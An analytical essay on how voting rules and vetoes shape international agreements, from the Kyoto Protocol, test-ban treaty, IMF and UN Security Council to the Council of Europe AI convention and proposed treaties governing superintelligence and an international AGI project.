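The United States had no vote on the Framework Convention on AI and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, but it influenced the text more than most of the countries that had one. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, produced the convention. Eleven non-member states also took part in the negotiations: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. They and the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, could attend the drafting sessions and propose wording.

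The drafting committee sought consensus, and ministers adopted the text in May 2024. If consensus had failed, the organisation's Statute would have allowed its members to adopt the convention with two-thirds of the votes cast, as long as those votes also came from a majority of all members. Only members would have had a vote. If all 46 had voted, 31 could have adopted a strict convention and 16 could have blocked one.

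The main dispute was over whether the convention should cover private companies. An early draft from 2023 covered both public and private users of AI. The United States wanted the convention to apply to public authorities, with each country free to decide whether to extend it to companies. The news site Euractiv reported in January 2024 that the European Commission planned to resist this proposal. A year earlier, Euractiv had reported that the United States had persuaded the other negotiators to draft in meetings closed to civil-society groups, because it did not want its negotiating positions to become public.

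Under the compromise in Article 3 of the final text, each party must apply the whole convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the convention's purpose. Each party declares whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by "taking other appropriate measures", and it may change its declaration at any time.

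If a ministry used AI to decide on welfare claims, every party would have to ensure oversight, documentation and a way for claimants to complain. If a bank used the same technology to decide on loans, one party could impose the same duties by law, while another could declare that its existing consumer law and some guidance were enough. The convention's explanatory report expects countries that choose the second course to develop their approach over time, but it sets no deadline.

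The rest of the convention is general. Parties undertake to uphold principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. They must have a way of assessing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights and democracy, and must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. People affected by important AI decisions should be able to get enough information to challenge them. National defence falls outside the convention, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. A conference of the parties reviews how they carry out the convention, which creates no court or fines.

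The United States had no vote on the Council of Europe's AI convention, so its influence came from the threat to stay out. American companies develop many of the leading AI models, so a convention that the United States rejected would have looked like a regional agreement. The Council's members wanted to satisfy the United States more than any other state, and since they could not outvote it, they chose to make concessions to get its signature.

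The convention's loose clause on private companies also changed little at home for the 27 EU members, because their AI Act already covered those companies. People in countries without such a law lost more. The United States was not solely responsible for the clause, because some members of the Council of Europe also wanted flexibility, and the exemption for national security suited most governments.

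The United States signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024, as did the EU, the United Kingdom, Israel and several smaller European countries. A year later, no signatory had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from Council of Europe members, so the United States cannot block it by declining to ratify.

By then the American government had changed. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. US ratification became unlikely, but the private-sector clause stayed as it was, and any party can use its looser option whether or not the United States ever joins. The negotiators could have limited this risk by making that option available only to states that ratified within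 a few years.

### The UN's scientific panel and dialogue

On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence about AI's risks and opportunities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together once a year. Its first meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

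Governments could agree on this because they had kept the terms weak. The panel deals only with civilian uses of AI, and its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The dialogue ends with a summary by its two chairs rather than a negotiated text that could commit states to anything. No state used or needed a veto, but the wish for general agreement had already made the resolution less ambitious.

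The agreement broke down over who would sit on the panel. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 members, including American academics, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Under a consensus rule, the American objection would have blocked the appointments.

A far closer vote followed in November, on a Russian draft resolution supporting the panel and the dialogue (РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026)). The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the EU (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). In Russian state media, Russia's deputy UN envoy presented the result as a success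 against Western opposition (Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026)). EU governments had joined the consensus that created the panel, so they can hardly have been objecting to its existence.

The outcome depended heavily on how the Assembly counts votes. In a committee, a draft needs a majority of the members present and voting, which excludes those that abstain.

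| Rule applied to the November vote | Votes needed | Result with 79 in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast (the actual rule) | 69 of 136 | Adopted |
| Two-thirds of votes cast | 91 of 136 | Blocked |
| Majority with abstentions counted as no | 92 of 183 | Blocked |
| Majority of all UN members | 97 of 193 | Blocked |
| Consensus | No objection | Blocked |

The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority in the full Assembly for "important questions", such as recommendations on peace and security. Under that rule, the 57 opponents of the Russian draft could have blocked it. The Assembly has not treated resolutions about civilian AI as important questions.

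In New York, Russia relied on a majority to defeat Western objections about civilian AI, only days after it had used the consensus rule in Geneva to keep a majority from negotiating about weapons. The United States and the EU lost the New York vote together, though they were on opposite sides in some of the disputes over autonomous weapons. Governments seem to defend whichever rule favours them on the subject at hand, rather than hold a general view about whether AI rules should need consensus.

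The majority won little that it could enforce, because the UN General Assembly can only make recommendations to states, except on internal matters such as the UN's budget and appointments. It can set up a panel, pay for it and choose its members, but it cannot make a government regulate a company or make a developer hand over test results. The Assembly can decide by majority because states accept being outvoted when the result does not bind them.

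The threat to stay out did not stop the panel, because a group of scientists can review published research without the American government's consent. The threat may matter more for the panel's later work, because much of the evidence about the most capable models is inside a few American and Chinese companies, and the panel has no power to demand it. A government that declines to cooperate, or tells its companies they need not, could make the reports less useful without winning a vote.

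### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

The G20 is a forum of 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union. It has no charter or voting rule, and its leaders adopt joint declarations by consensus. These declarations are political promises rather than law, so an objection blocks only a statement. Unlike the Council of Europe, the G20 includes the United States, China and Russia as full members.

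The consensus requirement has proved weaker in the G20 than in the CCW. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 and told South Africa, the host, that it opposed any declaration in the G20's name. The leaders who attended adopted one anyway, with passages on AI. Argentina attended but said it could not endorse the text, and South Africa still announced that the declaration had wide consensus support. In a body without written rules, the chair has some freedom to decide what counts as an objection, but a declaration adopted this way does not commit a government that boycotted the summit.

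Britain will hold the presidency in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed using it to agree on a "Manchester Compact" for AI, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office published the plan as *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

Some of these subjects will probably be harder to agree on than others. A general statement that humans must stay in control would require little of governments, and Washington and Beijing have already discussed the idea with each other. Independent checks could require American and Chinese companies to open their unreleased models to outsiders, and incident reports could expose weaknesses to rivals. If the compact has to satisfy every member, those provisions are the most likely to end up only encouraging voluntary action, much as "negotiate" became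 "elaborate" in Geneva.

Britain could instead publish the compact as a separate document and invite countries to sign it. No government could then veto the text, but any could decline to sign, and Britain would have to decide how much to concede for an American or Chinese signature. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

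## Which treaty rules have limited blocking, and at what cost?

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons stalled because most states wanted a rule and a few did not. Negotiators on climate, nuclear tests, the ozone layer and landmines faced the same problem and tried several ways around it. None could change the fact that a treaty does not normally bind a state that hasn't accepted it. A government that loses its veto over a text can still refuse to join, or leave later.

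The Arab League shows that changing a voting rule may achieve little by itself. According to *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023), the League required unanimity when it began in 1945 and now decides by majority, but its decisions bind only the states that accept them. A single member can no longer stop the others from adopting a decision.

### When will an outvoted state comply?

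Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, ask when governments will obey a majority that cannot force them to. In their model, an organisation of N states repeatedly decides whether to take a joint action. The action works only if every member takes part, in which case each receives a benefit B. Taking part costs a state either θ<sub>L</sub>, which is less than B, or θ<sub>H</sub>, which is more. Each state knows only its own cost, so the members vote to find out how many favour the action. They choose the voting rule before they know which side they will be on.

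If a court could enforce the votes, the best threshold would be the smallest number of supporters whose gains outweigh the other members' losses:

q* = N × (θ<sub>H</sub> − B) / (θ<sub>H</sub> − θ<sub>L</sub>), rounded up

Without a court, an outvoted state compares what it saves by defecting with what it loses afterwards, since the others respond to any defection by ending cooperation for good. Majority rule survives if

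θ<sub>H</sub> − B ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × U(q*)

The left side is what the outvoted state saves by defecting once. On the right, U(q*) is a member's average net benefit per decision under the majority rule, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a government gives to the next decision relative to the present one. If the condition fails, the best rule that states will obey is unanimity, under which no state has to act against its own interest.

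Suppose three coastal states decide each year whether to close a shared fishing ground. A closure that all three respect is worth 10 to each. It costs a state 4 in a good year and 18 in a bad one, and each state has an even chance of either, independently of the others. If two states are in favour and one is against, a closure leaves the three jointly better off by 6 + 6 − 8 = 4. If only one is in favour, it leaves them jointly worse off by 10. The best threshold is therefore two votes out of three, which gives each state an average of 1.25 a year, compared with 0.75 under unanimity.

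But the outvoted state can save 8 by sending its boats out anyway. It will comply only if 8 ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × 1.25, so δ must be at least 0.865. A government that values next year's benefits at 80% of this year's would defect. If the three states took such a decision every six months, the same government would value the next decision at about 89% of the present one and would comply. Maggi and Morelli conclude that majority rule suits organisations that decide often and have stable member governments, because a government that expects to lose office soon has less reason to protect future cooperation.

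Raising the voting threshold to a level short of unanimity doesn't help. If seven votes out of ten is the best rule but states won't obey decisions made under it, they won't obey decisions made by nine out of ten either, because an outvoted state would gain just as much by defecting and membership would be worth less.

In the model, majority rule is easier to sustain when states have similar interests. Suppose the three coastal states have the same costs in half of all years and independent costs, as before, in the other half. Majority rule is then worth 2.125 a year to each state, and the δ it requires falls to 0.79. Its advantage over unanimity shrinks, but a defector has more to lose.

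Maggi and Morelli also find that an organisation may do best with unanimity for high-stakes decisions and majority rule for technical ones, as in the EU. Payments to the outvoted states make majority rule easier to sustain, though not if governments care too little about the future. More tentatively, the paper suggests that the best workable rule may give vetoes only to powerful members that would lose little if the organisation broke up, because they are harder to deter from defecting. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2020) studies a related model in which the best rule resembles the distribution of voting power in the UN.

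Two assumptions limit what the model can explain. It assumes that states don't know which side they will be on, but they often do, especially in arms control. It also assumes away free riders, because states that stay out get no benefit even in a version where some members can act without the rest. A country that keeps burning coal still gains from the emissions cuts that others pay for, so the temptation to stay out of a climate treaty is stronger than the condition implies.

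### Kyoto's emissions threshold

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries. Governments did not want to accept costly limits while their main competitors stayed out. Article 25 therefore required at least 55 countries to ratify the protocol before it took effect, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. This meant that industrialised countries with more than 45% of those emissions could block it by not ratifying.

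The official emissions table, in the copy of the protocol from Brazil's science ministry (MCTIC), lists the United States at 36.1%, Russia at 17.4% and Japan at 8.5%. The table below uses the tonnages behind these percentages.

| Industrialised countries staying out | Share of 1990 emissions | Can the protocol take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% | Yes |
| United States and Japan | 44.7% | Yes |
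| United States and Russia | 53.5% | No |
| United States, Australia and Japan | 46.8% | No |
| Russia, Japan, Germany, United Kingdom, Canada and Italy | 44.0% | Yes |

The United States could not block the Kyoto Protocol alone. But after President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, the remaining countries had 63.9% of the emissions, only 8.9 points more than the 55% required. Russia was then the only country that could block the protocol by itself, because the others had just 46.5% without it. Japan's share was slightly too small to do the same, but Japan could have blocked the protocol with a partner as small as Denmark.

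Australia announced in June 2002 that it would also stay out, which reduced the margin to 6.8 points. Germany or Japan could then also have blocked the treaty alone, but both had just ratified it.

Russia used its position well. The protocol already allowed it to emit as much as in 1990 and sell any unused allowances, and the collapse of Soviet industry had since cut its emissions by about a third. In late 2001, negotiators nearly doubled the credit it could claim for its forests. In May 2004, the EU settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up ratification. Russia delivered its ratification that November (UN News, *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*), and the protocol took effect on 16 February 2005 (UN Treaty Collection, *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework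 Convention on Climate Change*).

The threshold thus gave Russia influence it would not have had under a simple count of countries. Its threat to stay out worked like a veto, because its absence would have kept the protocol from taking effect for anyone. Without the emissions test, though, the protocol might have bound a group of countries too small to matter, and some of them might not have ratified.

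The parties kept more control over later changes. They can adopt an amendment by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails, but it takes effect only after three-quarters of them have accepted it, and it binds only the parties that have accepted it. Changing a country's emissions target also requires that country's written consent. In 2012 the parties adopted an amendment setting new targets for the years to 2020. Of the 192 parties, 144 had to accept it, so 49 could delay it by not acting. It took effect on 31 December 2020, the day the targets expired. Canada had meanwhile left the protocol, which the rules allowed on one year's notice.

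### The 44 states of the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. States negotiated it from 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that works by consensus. A dispute over the mandate had already blocked progress there for years, according to *History of the Treaty*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. In August 1996 India blocked the finished text. Australia and others took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

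The treaty's supporters had avoided one veto, but the text gave a veto to each of 44 listed states, because it can take effect only when all of them have ratified it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, these are the members of the conference with nuclear power or research reactors. The list was meant to include every country that might build a bomb. Britain, China and Russia, in particular, did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. India objected to this clause too, because it put pressure on India to join after it had said it would not.

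Thirty years later, nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023. The treaty has 179 parties, but any one of the nine states could keep it from taking effect even if the other eight ratified.

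The list also gives governments a reason to wait. A government that ratifies first gets no binding commitment from its rivals, and any one of those rivals can keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying. If ratification by three-quarters of the list (33 states) had been enough, the treaty would now bind all 179 parties, but not most of the nuclear-armed states.

The treaty has probably done some good even without taking effect. States have carried out fewer than 12 nuclear test explosions in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945, and a worldwide network of monitoring stations already operates. However, most nuclear powers had stopped testing by 1996, so the treaty cannot explain all of the decline. Until it takes effect, its ban is not legally binding and states cannot use it to demand on-site inspections. A text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025)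 for the treaty's 2025 conference stresses that voluntary moratoria do not have the same permanent, binding effect as the treaty would have in force. The United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing late that year.

### Binding adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer, a majority can tighten the limits for every party, including those that voted against the change. Article 2(9), in the text from Japan's industry ministry, METI, requires the parties to seek consensus first. If that fails, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt an "adjustment", which governments do not have to ratify. According to a note in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, adjustments bind all parties, normally six months after the UN has notified them.

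At first the two-thirds also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, so the heaviest users could together block an adjustment, however few they were. Developing countries used little, so they had little say. The 1990 London Amendment, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced this test with a double majority. An adjustment now needs a majority of the developing countries that qualify for special treatment under Article 5 and a majority of the other parties.

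If 100 developing and 50 other countries vote, an adjustment needs 100 votes, including at least 51 from developing countries and 26 from the others. Any 51 countries can therefore block it, as can 50 developing countries or 25 of the others, who make up only a sixth of the voters. No country can block an adjustment alone, and neither group can impose one on the other.

The parties have used this power often. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists rounds in 1990, 1992, 1995 and 1997, among others. The original text required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. The 1990 adjustments required a complete phase-out by 2000, and the 1992 adjustments moved the date up to 1996. The parties reached these decisions by consensus and have never needed the two-thirds vote. Still, a reluctant government has less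 to gain from holding out if it knows it can be outvoted, as Novak argues of the Council of the EU.

Governments could accept binding adjustments to the Montreal Protocol partly because their scope is narrow. Adjustments can change the limits and dates for substances the protocol already covers, but adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties therefore had to use the slower amendment process in 2016 to phase down HFCs, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. This division resembles Maggi and Morelli's combination of majority rule for technical decisions and unanimity for sensitive ones.

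Payments and trade restrictions also kept countries in the protocol. A fund set up in 1990 pays developing countries' costs of switching to other chemicals, and China and India joined soon afterwards. Parties restrict trade in the controlled substances with countries outside the protocol, so leaving would be expensive. Every UN member has joined. The voting rule explains little of this, since the industry found affordable substitutes sooner than most people expected. In a treaty without substitutes, payments or trade restrictions, the same rule might have led countries to leave.

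### The American veto at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, gives its 191 members votes roughly in proportion to their economic size. Most day-to-day decisions, such as approving a loan, need half the votes. Major decisions need 85%, so any group with more than 15% can block them. The United States has 16.49% and can therefore veto major decisions alone, as the Congressional Research Service notes. No other member has nearly enough votes to do this, but groups of them can. Japan, China and Italy, for example, together have 15.24%. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa have 14.15%, but could block if Indonesia joined them.

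Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculates Banzhaf indices for both thresholds.

| Member | Share of votes | Banzhaf index at 50% | Banzhaf index at 85% | Can block alone at 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.49% | 23.26% | 2.91% | Yes |
| Japan | 6.14% | 5.54% | 2.91% | No |
| China | 6.08% | 5.49% | 2.91% | No |
| Italy | 3.02% | 2.78% | 2.82% | No |
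| Brazil | 2.22% | 2.05% | 2.59% | No |

At the IMF's 85% threshold, the United States is the only member with a veto, yet it has the same index as Japan and China. Coleman's power to prevent action, which should be better at detecting vetoes, barely separates them either. It is 1 for the United States, which belongs to every winning coalition. Dividing the other members' indices by the American one gives their values, which are more than 0.99 for Japan and 0.89 for Brazil. This is because both measures treat all coalitions as equally likely. Very few random coalitions reach 85%, and those that do usually barely exceed it, so losing almost any large member would defeat them. Real IMF proposals usually have far more support than that, and Japan's refusal alone would not stop them.

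The American veto has delayed a quota increase that the United States itself voted for. In December 2023, governors with 92.86% of the votes approved a 50% increase in members' quotas, the money they commit to the Fund, according to the IMF's *Sixteenth General Review of Quotas* (2023). They could not have reached that figure without the United States. But the increase takes effect only when members with 85% of the quotas have also consented in writing, and the American government needs permission from Congress to give its consent. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of the quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States, which holds about 17.4%, had not. Its consent would have been enough to complete the increase, and the other missing members could not reach 85% without it.

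The following April, Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters that the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic that Congress would give its approval that year. In May the Fund moved the deadline to 15 November 2026, according to another IMF paper, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026), and in June a proposal before the House Rules Committee (2026) would have authorised American consent. An earlier reform, agreed in 2010, took effect only in 2016, largely because the American executive and Congress took five years to agree on it, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. In both cases the executive had supported the reform and Congress held it up, without anyone voting against it at the IMF.

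The United States can also use its veto to block changes that would end it. When the American share of votes was falling in the 1970s, IMF members raised the highest threshold from 80% to 85%. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* says that the formula used in 2010 would now take about 2.5 percentage points from the United States, leaving it with 14% and no veto, and give China more than seven. But any such change needs 85% of the votes. The 2023 increase avoided redistributing vote shares by raising every quota in the same proportion.

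In return, the Fund gets the participation and money of its largest member. Unlike most treaty bodies, it can also bind members to charter amendments they refused, with a few exceptions. Amendments take effect once three-fifths of the members, with 85% of the votes, have accepted them, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*. A country that needs loans from the Fund has a strong reason to accept an amendment it opposed rather than leave.

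Petróczy finds that a threshold of 58% or 60% would bring each member's voting power closest to its share of votes. At 58%, the American voting power index would be 16.94%, and 26% of all possible coalitions could pass a decision. But this threshold would also remove the American veto, which might make the United States less willing to contribute. Petróczy cites Blomberg and Broz's argument that rich countries provide more money when doing so gives them control.

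### Permanent vetoes and the Baruch Plan

The UN Security Council can impose obligations on all 193 UN members, most of which have no seat on it. In 2004, it required every state to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of terrorists. A decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. An elected member casts the deciding vote only if it joins after all five permanent members and exactly three other elected members, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 84/45,045, or 0.19%.

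| | 11 members, 7 votes needed (until 1965) | 15 members, 9 votes needed (since 1966) |
|---|---|---|
| Each permanent member | 19.74% | 19.63% |
| Each elected member | 0.22% | 0.19% |
| All elected members together | 1.30% | 1.86% |

A permanent member of the UN Security Council has about 105 times the voting power of an elected one, and adding four elected seats hardly changed that. This figure slightly exaggerates the gap because it leaves out abstentions. A permanent member can abstain and let a decision pass, while an elected member's abstention has the same effect as a no. Seven elected members can also block a decision, although they seldom act as a group.

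The great powers made the veto a condition of founding the UN in 1945. Smaller states disliked it but accepted it because the great powers would not have joined without it. The veto means the Security Council cannot act against a permanent member, or against a state that one of them protects. Removing it would require amending the Charter, and any permanent member can block an amendment.

In 1946, the United States tried to remove the veto on matters of atomic energy. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to a new UN commission on 14 June. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mines, and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member could use its veto to protect them. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working.

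The Soviet Union rejected this and insisted on keeping the veto. It proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, which only the United States had. If decisions had required any seven of 11 votes, with no veto, the Soviet Union's Shapley–Shubik index would have fallen from 19.7% to 9.1%. Its actual power would have been even lower, because blocking a decision would have required five votes and it could usually count on only one ally. In Maggi and Morelli's model, states accept majority rule because each expects to be on the winning side often enough, but the Soviet government had good reason to expect that it would nearly always lose.

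Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind an earlier version of the plan, thought that the clause removing the veto over punishment added nothing and made Soviet refusal certain. Under any voting rule, if a great power broke the treaty, the others would still have to decide whether to confront it, possibly by war. Baruch replied that a treaty would be worthless if its most powerful members could veto their own punishment. He had a point about the treaty's wording, but Acheson was more realistic about how states would behave.

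On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed the agreement of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further. The veto was probably not the decisive obstacle. The Soviet Union was already building its first bomb, which it tested in August 1949, and was very unlikely to admit foreign inspectors, and a compromise on voting would not have changed either of these things.

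### Leaving the consensus forum

When a few states block a text in a consensus body, the others can adopt it elsewhere. Two arms treaties came about this way, with different results.

In May 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on new limits on landmines, but the consensus rule prevented a ban. That October, Canada invited governments to negotiate one by the end of 1997. At the final talks, in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could decide if consensus failed. The United States attended and asked for a delay and for exceptions, including one for the mines that protect South Korea. With nearly 90 states taking part, it would have needed about 30 votes to block the text, and it had far fewer. It could still threaten to stay out, but the others preferred a strict ban without the United States to a weaker one with it. The treaty needed only 40 ratifications and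 took effect in March 1999.

About 160 countries belong to the landmine treaty, and its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined. For years their absence seemed tolerable, because trade in the mines almost ceased and even some countries outside the treaty restricted their use. Then Russia used mines on a large scale in Ukraine, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the treaty. The treaty's supporters had escaped Russia's veto by leaving the consensus forum, but they later lost members because Russia had not joined.

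The Arms Trade Treaty requires governments to assess whether weapons they export could be used for serious crimes, and to refuse the sale in some cases. In 2009 the United States agreed to join the negotiations on condition that they worked by consensus. This rule allowed Iran, North Korea and Syria to block the final text in March 2013. Its supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

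This late change of forum rescued the text but could not strengthen it, because the Assembly voted on a draft that negotiators had spent years adjusting to the wishes of the United States and other large exporters. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and in 2019 President Trump announced that it would not join. The negotiators had weakened the text to secure American participation and did not get it. China joined in 2020, but the United States, Russia and Israel are still outside. Together, those three supplied just over half of the world's exports of major arms from 2020 to 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

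The absence of large producers does less damage to a treaty on landmines than to one on arms sales. A country that clears its minefields makes its own people safer whatever Russia does, at least in peacetime, but if it refuses to sell a missile, the buyer may get it from an exporter outside the treaty. Maggi and Morelli draw a similar distinction in their model. If an action works with only some of the members, those in favour can go ahead without the rest once there are enough of them, but a separate treaty achieves nothing if the action needs everyone.

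### What each design gains and gives up

| Design | Who can block | What it gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority decisions that bind only those who accept them (Arab League) | No single member | Decisions despite objections | Any hold over the states that objected |
| Emissions threshold (Kyoto Protocol) | Industrialised countries with more than 45% of the group's 1990 emissions | Assurance that much of the problem is covered before anyone is bound | Concessions to whichever large emitter becomes decisive |
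| List of required states (test-ban treaty) | Any of 44 states | No obligation to stop testing before every listed rival has accepted the ban | Entry into force, 30 years on |
| Double majority with binding adjustments (Montreal Protocol) | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group | Fast changes that bind every party | Wide scope, since new substances still need ratification; money to keep poorer countries in |
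| Weighted votes with an 85% majority (IMF) | The United States alone, or others with more than 15% | The largest contributor's money, and amendments that bind nearly everyone | Reforms that Congress won't approve, including a fairer distribution of votes |
| Permanent vetoes (UN Security Council) | Any of five states, or seven elected members | Great-power membership and decisions that bind all UN members | Action against the five or those they protect |
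| A separate treaty (landmines, arms trade) | No state alone, once outside the consensus forum | A treaty despite the objectors, and a stricter one if supporters leave early | Major producers, and possibly members who feel threatened by them |

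## Who could block decisions in the proposed international AI bodies?

Several research groups have drafted treaties that would let an international body restrict AI development or take charge of it. No government has adopted one, but the drafts are specific enough to show who could block a decision. In one, the United States and China could each veto almost any decision, while in another the United States could settle most questions alone.

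### Two vetoes over a ban on superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a halt to work on artificial superintelligence, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The institute's leaders argue that such AI would lead to human extinction if built with anything like present methods. The draft agreement would ban training new models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, a limit some models had already exceeded by 2025, and require permission for training with more than 10<sup>22</sup>.

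An Executive Council governs the agreement and acts only by consensus. Its only initial members are the United States and China. A technical body under the Council, led by a director-general, monitors AI chips and training and proposes changes to the limits. Either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

Other countries that join have no vote, though the Council may invite some of them to its discussions. They have little to gain by staying out, because the draft denies AI chips to countries outside the agreement. Taiwan is an exception, since it makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound and admit inspectors without joining, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan would then have obligations but no vote, though its chip production would still give it influence.

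The vetoes are meant to accommodate the interests of the United States and China, because an agreement needs both countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The Council is small because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to consent to changes.

The draft leaves to negotiation whether the Council would admit more members. Each new member would have a veto. With two members, one of the four possible combinations of yes and no votes passes a decision; with five, one of 32 does. On Coleman's measures, growing from two members to five would leave each member's power to prevent action at 1 but reduce its power to initiate action from 1/3 to 1/31.

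The veto is most worrying when one country suspects the other of hiding a data centre. A "challenge inspection" of the site needs the Council's consensus, so either country can block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues take the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, and the country under suspicion has no vote.

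The draft partly makes up for this by letting the United States and China each run their own verification with satellites and intelligence services. The technical body must also give both countries all its information. If either refused an inspection, it might still be caught, and the refusal would make the other suspicious.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) instead proposes that a group of mostly democratic countries jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Its model is Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Forethought's earlier *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* left the voting shares to future work.

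In Intelsat's later years as an intergovernmental body, a member's investment, and therefore its vote, depended on how much it used the satellites each year. The proposed AGI version of Intelsat instead fixes the American share at 52%. The other eight founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) have 15% between them. Another 10% is reserved for countries that follow the rules, and later members can buy the remaining 23%. Companies can also buy shares, but only countries can vote.

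Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. Major decisions include the choice of company to build the AI, the principles the AI must follow, its deployment, amendments to the treaty and enforcement. The United States can block any of them because it has more than a third of the votes. Any four founders together can also block them, for example Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

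However, the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix leaves out the founders' test and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The eight smaller founders, with 15% of the equity, could then no longer block anything on their own. If the founders were the only voters at first, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78%, and could take even major decisions alone. It would keep that power until other countries held more than 11% of the equity as voting shares. The 10% reserved for countries that follow the rules would not be quite enough, even if it carried votes.

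If the two-thirds threshold instead applied to all equity, sold or unsold, the nine founders would together hold 67%, barely enough to pass a decision. Any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could then block it. A final treaty would have to specify which votes count.

Forethought defends the American majority as necessary to make the project feasible. In its view, the United States would probably dominate AI without the project anyway, and a project that one member can steer can also decide quickly. It considers a UN-led project less feasible and more vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council. China is not a founder because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse, but China could buy shares. Even if it bought the whole 23% for sale, it would fall short of the third it needs to block a major decision.

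The proposal also includes physical checks in case the United States ignores a vote. The leaders of all founding members would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. If it proved technically feasible, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the finished model, and unlocking it would require two-thirds of the founders. Four founders could therefore keep the model locked, whatever their voting shares. This might protect the smaller members better than any written rule, though half of the computing capacity would still be in the United States.

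### Pauses ordered by safety institutes

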